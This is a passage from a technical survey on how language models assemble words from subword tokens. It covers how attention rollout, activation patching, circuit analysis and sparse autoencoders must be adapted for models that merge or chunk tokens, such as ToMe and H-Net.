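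Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an *inner lexicon*, a stock of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. They also used it to shorten text by turning the gathered vectors, with a small trained correction, into new vocabulary entries for a frozen Llama 2 7B. The texts became 10.5% to 14.5% shorter. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9% with the new entries, 52.2% with the original vocabulary and 47.3% when each new entry started from the average of its pieces' embeddings. The lower accuracy with averaging is consistent with the trouble Lan and colleagues had averaging embeddings in a frozen model. The model can use a single vector for several tokens if that vector resembles one it would have computed itself.

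In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what information disappears from the last piece. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take one vector as input, to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a name such as *Star Wars*, or of a word with several pieces, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers of two Llama models. The other tokens of such names didn't show this drop.

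The term *token erasure* may be too strong, because a failed probe shows only that the information is no longer in the form the probe learned to detect. The effect is a poor way to list a model's units. A score based on it recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-piece words in a set of Wikipedia articles. Of the sequences it picked out, 45% were words or names in Llama 2 but only 5% in Llama 3.

### How the pieces combine

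These studies show where whole words appear, but less about which parts of a layer build them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) test this by splitting words that exist as single tokens, so that each split word can be compared with its intact version. They run the model on both versions and measure the cosine similarity, which they call *canonicity*, between the two vectors at the last position in the second-to-last layer.

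When a split word has high canonicity, the model is more likely to predict the same next token as it does after the intact word. Its top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When Busigin and Pinter split *advanced* into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", which would complete *draft* and *diet*. Splitting it into "ad" and "vanced" did not cause this error.

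They then built pairs of words that share one piece. *Poor* ("po", "or") comes together well, with a canonicity of 0.91, and *error* ("err", "or") comes together badly, at 0.48. The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. *Folder* ("fo", "lder") and *food* ("fo", "od") differ only in the last piece, so attention brings over nearly the same information in both. On about 6,000 pairs of each type, Busigin and Pinter copied internal vectors from the successful run into the failed one (a technique known as activation patching) and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. In Llama 2 7B, the process runs as follows:

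1. In the second layer (Layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero), attention at the last piece takes in a signal from the preceding piece. Copying this attention output closed 53% of the gap in pairs like *poor* and *error*, more than any other single component. Three of the layer's heads account for 39 points of it.
2. The signal is weak and specific to the first piece. The three heads write vectors that point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053.
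3. The MLP in the same layer combines the signal with the last piece's own vector. In pairs like *folder* and *food*, copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap, and copying the attention output closed 1%.

The evidence for the attention step is strong. Copying the same attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% between ordinary two-word sequences, such as *the cat* and *a cat*, on the same measure. Copying also raised the share of failed splits with the right next-token prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a copy from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

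The MLP result is harder to interpret, because the MLP output at "lder" would carry information about "lder" even if the MLP combined nothing. Setting that output to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so the MLP contributes, but the first layer's MLP mattered about as much.

Busigin and Pinter also argue against Kaplan and colleagues' view that the MLPs retrieve a stored word. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output up from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. But the scaling is applied after the MLP has computed its output, and gradually adding a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect. The disagreement may be small, since Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word.

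Words split into more pieces need more layers. In Llama 2 7B, 80% of the gap had closed after the third layer for two-piece words and after the seventh for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

### Twelve models

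The same two steps occur in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. For five of them, the table gives the layer (counting from one) after which 80% of the gap had closed.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Words in two pieces | Words in four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | penalty for distance | 6 | 18 |
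| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned table | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned table | 8 | 18 |

Busigin and Pinter place detokenisation in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. That range is about right for words split into two tokens, but BLOOM needed more than half its layers for words split into four. They attribute the differences between models to position encoding. With rotary encoding, a head can attend directly to the preceding position, whereas with a learned table it must first compute which position that is. This explanation fits all twelve models but remains untested. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokeniser and training data, but GPT-J is more than four times as large.

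The weights of GPT-2, which uses a learned position table, already help link pieces of the same word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the first layer's attention scores into six terms, some of which depend only on the two tokens and others only on their positions. The position terms favour nearby tokens whatever the text. One head's token term ranks real partners of a piece above other tokens about 88% of the time. For "iens", its two highest-scoring earlier pieces are "·sap" and "Al", which make *sapiens* and *Aliens*. Attending to the right piece is only the first step, however. In the two larger versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, only 2.3% of the gap had closed after the second layer.

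### Predicting success from an early layer

If early layers determine whether a split word's tokens combine into one unit, the outcome should be predictable from those layers' vectors. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged each group's vectors after the third layer of Llama 2 7B. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they scored each word by how far its vector points that way. AU-ROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen high-canonicity word scores higher than a randomly chosen low-canonicity one. They report an AU-ROC of 0.94 for split words on their own and 0.97 for split words inside Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on unseen words in sentences.

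These figures are for the best-studied model. Across all twelve models, AU-ROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. The test also leaves out the middle 60% of words, so it doesn't show how well the score separates borderline cases. The study covers only English words that the tokeniser would normally keep whole. Rare words and names, for which detokenisation probably matters most, have no single-token version to compare against.

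### Text split into single characters

Character-level input is a harder test because it removes every token boundary the model learned. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into characters. They counted a word's usual token as *recovered* if it was among the five best-matching vocabulary entries at any character position. The table shows results on the easy version of ARC, a set of school science questions.

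| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Recovery could be a by-product of the computation, so Yang and colleagues removed it. For each word they took the direction $w$ that the model's output vocabulary assigns to it, and subtracted that component from the vector $h$ at each of its characters:

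$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w$$

The removal ran from a chosen layer through the last one. Accuracy dropped substantially when it began in the early layers and hardly changed when it began late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those greatly reduced accuracy. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery in all three models.

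The experiment shows that the early word directions matter, but it doesn't fully isolate recovery. A removal that starts early also covers more layers, so some extra damage is expected. The measurement uses the input vocabulary while the removal uses the output vocabulary, and these are separate tables in Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen also recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost 2.3 points of accuracy to Llama's 35.8, which complicates the claim that recovery explains robustness. Yang and colleagues find a closer link between early recovery and robustness within a model family.

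### The pieces remain readable

After a model has represented a whole word in the vector of its last token, later layers still use the earlier tokens' vectors. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model repeat text from earlier in its context. Suppose Llama 2 7B is about to copy *windowpane*, which its tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Some heads attend to "window", the next token to write, while others attend to "ane", whose vector represents the whole word.

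Disabling the heads that attend to word ends impaired translation and synonym choice but not the copying of nonsense. Disabling the heads that attend to the next token broke the copying of nonsense. With 32 of these next-token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Two other models gave similar results, and the results for a third were less clear. The grouping in these models is therefore soft, meaning that the same layers can attend to the whole word at one position and to its separate pieces at others.

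The main network of a chunking model, such as the H-Net of Hwang and colleagues, does not have this option because it receives only one vector per chunk. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) measured how much such a restriction reduces performance. They trained 12-layer byte models in which some attention layers or MLPs process only one position per word, and the vectors at the other positions skip them. After general training on a billion words, they trained each model further on spelling and word-manipulation exercises from CUTE.

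| Design | Word manipulation | Average on three general tests | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers work on every byte | 94.0% | 41.2% | 1.00 |
| Middle ten layers work on one position per word | 0.0% | 39.8% | 2.17 |
| Same, but attention covers every byte | 64.0% | 39.7% | 1.31 |
| Same, but MLPs cover every byte | 1.4% | 39.2% | 1.43 |
| Subword Transformer | 35.5% | 42.4% | 2.21 |

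The general scores hardly differ, so a model can lose its access to letters without doing noticeably worse on ordinary tests. Most of the ability comes back when attention alone covers all the bytes, so the ability depends on being able to read the other positions. The loss was less complete in 24-layer models trained on four times as much text. After the same exercises, the design with 18 word-level layers in the middle reached 91.6%, against 97.5% for the plain byte model. When the exercises made up only 1% of the further training data, the scores were 26.4% and 55.8%. The restricted model can learn the task, but it seems to need more focused training.

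### Similar units from different computations

Both kinds of model form vectors that summarise whole words, Llama 2 at the word's last piece and H-Net usually at the space just after the word. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the causal mask would produce the same result anyway. No earlier position has access to the whole word, and the model needs it immediately for the next prediction. The computations must also differ in detail, since H-Net's Mamba-2 encoder has no attention heads and therefore no counterpart to the three heads that Busigin and Pinter found.

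The byte models of Wang and colleagues, which have no chunking, come closest to a direct test. When their one-billion-parameter model copied short phrases, attention in the middle layers concentrated near the ends of words, even with the spaces deleted. To impose a hierarchy on the trained model, they then divided each prompt into spans of about four bytes, averaged the vectors in each span for some of the layers, and added the resulting updates back to the individual bytes. Layers 21 to 27 of 28 could run on the shortened sequence with almost no loss in performance on several tests, whereas the same procedure hurt a subword model's performance at nearly every depth.

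Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a hierarchy of local units and global processing can emerge without being built in. Several features of the experiment weaken that reading. A separate small model chose the spans by cutting the text wherever a byte was hard to predict, so they aren't units that the large model had formed. Only the byte model had practice with averaged vectors, because it received averages of four consecutive bytes as input for the first 30% of its training. The spans also differed in size. Four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes, and averaging over that much text removes far more detail than averaging over four letters.

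## What interpretability methods assume about positions

Each position in Llama 2 belongs to the same token at every layer, so researchers tracing how the model assembles a word knew which vector to copy and where to put it. Four common interpretability methods rely on this fixed match between positions and tokens, and each fails differently when a network merges, drops or regroups its vectors.

No published study seems to apply circuit analysis or sparse autoencoders to H-Net, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) or Bolmo. The closest work to activation patching on these models is the vector-swapping test on the small H-Net pilot models described earlier. A few studies cover vision models that merge or prune tokens. The extensions to adaptive models below are therefore derived from the methods' formulas, use invented numbers, and still need to be tested in experiments.

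### Attention rollout with merged vectors

*Attention rollout* estimates how much each input token contributes to each vector at a later layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average a layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$, add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results layer by layer:

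$$B_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R_\ell = B_\ell\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Attention rollout adds an identity matrix to each layer's attention weights, which assumes that the vector leaving a layer at position 7 continues the one that entered at position 7. "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. At the last layer, rollout's rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each token was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, neither correlated well with another measure of importance (0.13 and 0.09).

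If four vectors enter a layer and two leave it, the next $B_\ell$ is a 2 × 2 matrix and cannot multiply the 4 × 4 matrix from the layer before. The missing factor is the reduction step $W_\ell$, which has a row for each new vector and a column for each old one. Token Merging (ToMe) merges just after attention, so the order is

$$R_\ell = W_\ell\,B_\ell\,R_{\ell-1}$$

Without the attention factors, this is the provenance matrix defined earlier. With them, it also counts what attention moved between vectors. Suppose the first layer has the weights

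$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3&0.3&0.3&0.1\\ 0.3&0.3&0.3&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.5&0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ 0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

and merges tokens 1 and 2 into one vector and tokens 3 and 4 into another. The product is

$$R_1 = W_1B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40&0.40&0.15&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.55&0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the two merged vectors then attend to each other with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and nothing merges in the second layer, the result is

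$$R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8&0.2\\ 0.1&0.9 \end{pmatrix}R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.33&0.33&0.23&0.11\\ 0.085&0.085&0.51&0.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to 1 and has an entry for every original token, so it can still be drawn as a heatmap over the image. A simpler approach would run rollout on the merged vectors alone and spread each score evenly over the patches in the group. The second vector would give 0.45 each to tokens 3 and 4, whereas the full product gives them 0.51 and 0.32. The difference comes entirely from the attention before the merge, because later layers multiply whole rows of $R_1$ and can't separate two tokens that share a vector.

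If the merged vectors are identical, every row of $R$ except the merged one is the same as without merging, because ToMe's $\log s$ term gives the merged vector the combined weight of the vectors it replaces. The merged row is the average of the rows it replaces. In a classifier, the heatmap usually comes from the class token's row, which ToMe never merges, so it would be exactly the heatmap the full-length model gives. In practice, merged vectors are rarely identical, so the heatmap is as approximate as the merging.

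The merges are also easy to record. The code in *Token Merging* returns each layer's merge as a function that works on any matrix, and the paper uses this to trace the final vectors back to their source patches. Applying the function to an identity matrix gives a table of which old vectors went into which new ones, and dividing by group sizes turns this table into $W_\ell$.

Refinements of rollout need the same correction. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) also weight each token by how much a step changes its vector's length and direction. This requires one vector before the step and one after it at every position, but a token merged from three others has three earlier vectors. The method can still be adapted to ToMe, which merges tokens between attention and the MLP. Wu, Duan and colleagues treat these as separate steps, so neither step spans a merge, and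 $W_\ell$ can go between their two matrices.

### Merging with learned weights

This method requires known merge weights. Swin, an image model that attends within small windows, shortens its sequence by concatenating the vectors of each 2 × 2 block of patches and passing them through a learned projection. Each patch's share of the result then varies by channel, so no single number describes it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) leaves Swin out of its rollout comparison because Swin has no class token and its windows don't define a path between every pair of tokens.

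*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) works backwards through such models from the score of the predicted class. It divides the score among the vectors of each earlier layer, so that the shares always add up to the score. A learned merge is a linear map, and one rule covers both it and the other ways these models reduce resolution. Across ten architectures, none of the earlier attribution methods tested was reliable on every family.

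They also found a failure that ordinary tests miss. When they extended an existing method to models with merging, the total share in deep layers sometimes fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right object, because even a map that sums to zero has a highest point. A plausible heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a method still works after the token set changes. They didn't test ToMe, but its averaging is also linear, so the same rule should apply if the matching is held fixed.

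### A patch can change its role without merging

Rollout's identity matrix can mislead even when every vector keeps its position. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) measured how much each image patch matters at four depths. At each depth, they kept a random tenth of the patches from that layer onwards, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the model's confidence in runs that kept a given patch with its confidence in runs that dropped it. They then correlated the patch rankings across depths.

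For seven of eight pretrained models, the average correlation between depths was 0.75 to 0.91. For SigLIP 2 it was 0.28, although two runs at the same depth agreed at 0.56 to 0.88, so noise doesn't explain the difference. SigLIP 2 has no class token or other extra tokens, and some of its patches turn into *sinks*, unusually long vectors that hold information about the whole image. Protecting the five longest vectors from removal cut the importance that fell outside the object by up to 62%. DINOv3, one of the consistent models, collapsed when its extra tokens were removed.

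A heatmap that attributes a sink to the background patch where it started is misleading in any architecture. Merging could make this worse, since ToMe exempts only the class token from merging and might average a sink with an ordinary patch. Running the same removal experiment on SigLIP 2 with ToMe enabled could test this.

### Why the map fails for H-Net

Each row of H-Net's $W$ contains a single 1, because the model keeps only the vectors at boundary bytes. In the earlier example, *the cat sat*, it keeps bytes 1, 4 and 8 of 11. The provenance matrix therefore has eight empty columns, as if the main network received only a *t* and two spaces. Information about the other letters also reaches the main network, because the encoder mixes the byte vectors before this selection, but the matrix leaves that mixing out.

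A vector that the main network never receives also reaches the decoder directly, through the projection that Hwang and colleagues add at every byte. Putting the two paths together gives

$$R = D\,\bigl(a\,U\,R_{\text{main}}\,W + b\,I\bigr)\,E$$

where $E$ and $D$ are the mixing done by the encoder and decoder, $U$ copies the smoothed chunk outputs back to the bytes, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the two paths. Rollout supplies $R_{\text{main}}$, and the boundary scores determine $W$ and $U$ exactly. But the encoder and decoder consist of Mamba-2 layers, which have no attention weights to multiply, so $E$ and $D$ are missing. Nishankar and colleagues' method would not fill the gap as it stands, because they say that this kind of layer needs a rule of its own.

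BLT is an easier case because its encoder and decoder are Transformers, and the cross-attention that forms each chunk vector uses a rectangular matrix of weights that can take the place of $W$.

A researcher could recover $E$ for H-Net by changing one byte at a time, holding the boundaries fixed, and measuring how far each kept vector moves. They could then test the completed map by blanking out bytes and recording the change in the final prediction, as Abnar and Zuidema did with tokens.

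### Activation patching when the boundaries move

*Activation patching* tests what a vector does by replacing it with the vector from another run, called the donor run. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which overwrites the output of one attention head at one position with the donor run's value and lets everything else compute as normal. The method assumes that the position exists and plays the same role in both runs.

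Suppose an H-Net reads *the cat sat* and *the yak sat*, and the unusual *y* causes an extra boundary at the following letter. The main network receives these vectors:

| Slot | *the cat sat*: the vector has read | *the yak sat*: the vector has read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | t |
| 2 | the· | the· |
| 3 | the·cat· | the·ya |
| 4 | – | the·yak· |

Copying slot 3 from the first run into the second replaces a vector that helps to predict the last letter of *yak* with one computed after the model has read a whole word. We therefore learn little about cats and yaks if the prediction changes. Matching the slots by byte is better, since byte 8 is slot 3 in the first run and slot 4 in the second, but the second run's extra vector at *a* has no match in the first.

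Patching inside the encoder avoids the mismatch, since both texts have 11 bytes, but it can change the chunking as well as the content. H-Net's score at a byte compares that byte's vector with the one before it, so replacing one encoder vector changes two scores and may create or remove a boundary. In BLT, changing the text can move the boundaries, but patching internal vectors can't, because a separate model sets the boundaries from the text alone.

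The remedy is to force the boundaries. Write $y(x, b)$ for the quantity of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one continuation over another, when it reads text $x$ with boundaries $b$. Running both texts with both sets of boundaries gives four numbers:

| | Boundaries of *cat* text | Boundaries of *yak* text |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* text | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| *yak* text | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The total change is 3.0 points, from 4.0 to 1.0. When the text is changed first, it accounts for 2.5 points and the new boundaries for 0.5. When the boundaries are changed first, they account for 1.0 and the text for 2.0. The results differ by half a point because the effect of a boundary depends on the text around it, and a study that reports only one order would miss this interaction.

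In H-Net, the forced run has to take both the yes-or-no boundary decisions and the scores from the donor, because the smoothing step uses the scores as weights. The two texts also need the same number of bytes, or some rule for matching their parts.

The main objection is that forced boundaries may be unlike any the model saw in training, so a drop in performance might reflect unfamiliarity. Random boundaries at the same rate would provide a baseline, much as shifted boundaries do for boundary enrichment. The boundary retraining that Haltiuk plans for Bolmo would remove the objection if it works. Forcing can also help a model. BLT improved when Vera Zúñiga forced a boundary after each "=", and because the text was the same, the whole gain came from the chunking.

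Models that merge or skip tokens have the same problem, though it is harder to see. In ToMe, patching a vector can change which vectors match in every later layer, so a clean experiment would store the matches from one run and replay them in the other. In Mixture-of-Depths, a layer processes only a limited number of tokens, so changing one token's score can affect whether another is processed. In the earlier eight-token example, raising token 7's score from 0.4 to 0.65 pushes token 5 out of the layer, even though token 5's own score is still 0.6.

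Misaligned positions can greatly reduce a video model's own accuracy. Some video models link frames by having each patch attend to the same place in other frames. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *Video, How Do Your Tokens Merge?*, found that merging across frames breaks this link, so they merged within each frame separately. The accuracy of one such model, TimeSformer, still fell from 50.7% to 25.1% on a dataset of hand movements where order in time matters. ViViT, which attends across all frames at once and needs no such link, fell only from 50.6% to 50.2%. TimeSformer probably lost more because separate merging left the same slot covering different places in different frames, though the models also differ in other ways.

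### Circuits whose slots hold different tokens

A *circuit* is a small part of a network, such as a few heads and MLPs, that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as moving information between positions. The head's output is $A\,X\,W_V W_O$, where $A$ determines which positions information moves between and $W_V W_O$ determines what information moves. When one head feeds another, the product of their $A$ matrices describes how information moves through both, provided that column $i$ of the later head's matrix and row $i$ of the earlier head's matrix refer to the same token for every $i$.

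Even in ordinary models, ignoring positions changes which circuits researchers find. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on a task about who received an object. Adding a connection's scores over positions lets positive and negative effects cancel, which changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas using a different sample of the data changed 3.9%. To handle texts of different lengths, they use a *schema*, which labels stretches of text by role, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each stretch.

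A schema could also align two inputs with different chunks, but it would have to label each kept vector by the text it was computed from, which in H-Net is not the text of its chunk. *InversionView* (2024) notes that no fixed alignment works for some tasks, such as counting characters, where the relevant positions change with each input. One can draw a single circuit in which every position feeds one complicated node, or draw a separate circuit for each input and explain each one. Adaptive chunks could cause this problem even in ordinary tasks.

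Compressed caches change what a column of $A$ refers to. In the earlier KVCompose example, the two slots hold tokens 4 and 1 for the first head and tokens 2 and 4 for the second. Suppose both heads give the slots weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A plot by slot shows two identical heads. In fact, the first attends mostly to token 4 and the second mostly to token 2. The correction is a table $T_h$ for each head, with a row per slot and a column per token:

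$$A_1T_1 = (0.1,\;0,\;0,\;0.9), \qquad A_2T_2 = (0,\;0.9,\;0,\;0.1)$$

After this step, both rows are indexed by token, and the usual products make sense again. Rollout needs the same correction, because averaging the heads slot by slot would otherwise mix two different tokens. When heads merge cache entries, as in Dynamic Memory Compression, $T_h$ is head $h$'s provenance matrix at that step.

Relabelling can't recover a token that every head has dropped. If a circuit found in the full model relies on such a token, the compressed model must use another route or fail. One could test this by identifying a circuit with the full cache, disabling its heads, then compressing the cache and disabling the same heads again. If the compressed model does the task equally well with and without those heads, it is using another route.

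### Sparse autoencoders and granularity

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to interpret each entry, or *feature*, by looking at the inputs that activate it. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes the standard training set, in which every token position counts as one example. This works if all the vectors represent about the same amount of input.

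Merged vectors don't fit the assumptions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Suppose a feature for feathers has strength 1.0 in one patch and 0 in another, and the SAE ignores strengths below 0.6. Averaging the two patches gives 0.5, so the feature is lost. Averaging the first patch with three that lack the feature gives 0.25. A merged vector may also combine more features from its patches than the SAE's limit allows. A region of sky that supplied 40 vectors before merging may supply only one, so common backgrounds become rare in the training data unless each vector is weighted by the number of patches it represents.

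In an ordinary Transformer, the granularity of the activations used to train an SAE affects which features it learns. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 21 of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, using either single tokens or averages over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 dictionary entries, 34.8% of the span-level entries stood for a stable concept that no surface pattern explained, compared with 17.2% of the token-level entries. After cue words such as "wait" were removed from passages where a model changes its plan, the span-level SAE detected 66% of the passages and the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

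These spans are far longer than an H-Net chunk of about five bytes, and the averaged vectors came from a model that had processed the text one token at a time. So the result doesn't predict what an SAE would find in H-Net's main network. It does suggest that features from models with different chunk lengths aren't directly comparable, since chunk length alone would cause some of the difference.

The simplest precaution is to train one SAE for each kind of vector. *DLM-Scope* trains separate SAEs for masked and unmasked positions in a text model that fills in masked words. An H-Net would need at least three SAEs, one each for the encoder, the main network and the decoder.

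Interpreting the features also requires deciding which text to show beside each active vector. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), which uses H-Net's chunking for robot actions, keeps the vector at the first element of each chunk and describes it as a summary of the chunk, but it can't be one if the encoder reads only from left to right. Labelling H-Net's features by the chunk drawn around them would make the same mistake. To settle which text to use, one could train an SAE on H-Net's chunk vectors, write two explanations for each feature, one from the text before the boundary byte and one from the text after it, and check which better predicts the feature's activity on new text.

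### The boundary as a readable variable

Chunking models are arguably easier to interpret in one respect, because they represent their grouping decisions explicitly. H-Net computes a score for every byte and turns it into a yes-or-no decision that determines where the main network runs. Researchers can read and change that decision without training a probe. Bolmo, the model of Minixhofer and colleagues, also gives a probability for each boundary as it generates text. An ordinary Transformer groups the pieces of words too, through detokenisation, but it has no such variable, and attempts to list its units from internal vectors have recovered few of them.

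*Right Reset* (2026) supports part of this argument. In ordinary left-to-right language models, removing earlier text changes how the model processes later text, and that change reveals much more about boundaries than jumps between neighbouring vectors, attention patterns or raw likelihood do. The comparison is loose because the units in that work seem to be passages more than words. H-Net's score also measures a jump between neighbouring vectors, but there the jump is informative because the model is trained to use it to place boundaries.

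Boundaries can still be detected in models that don't explicitly define them. In the plain byte model that Wang and colleagues describe in *Byte Language Models*, many bytes have almost no loss, and the large losses occur mostly near the edges of the units that the model's attention seems to use. The loss on each byte would therefore roughly locate the boundaries with no extra computation.

An explicit decision also shows where the main network ran, but not why it ran there or what the resulting vector represents. The boundary reliably records one step in the computation, but the comparison of H-Net with SOMBRERO suggested that it is much weaker evidence about units of meaning.

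An experiment on a full-size H-Net could separate these two uses; the pilot models may have been too small to show a difference. Hwang and colleagues have released their trained models, so a researcher could swap stretches of text between inputs, with boundaries forced, and compare stretches that match a chunk with equally long ones that cut across chunks. If swapping the matching stretches has a larger effect, the boundaries mark units that the network uses. Running the same comparison on a plain byte model, with stretches chosen by its loss or by the *Right Reset* method, would show whether H-Net's explicit boundary variable reveals more than a good readout from a model without one.
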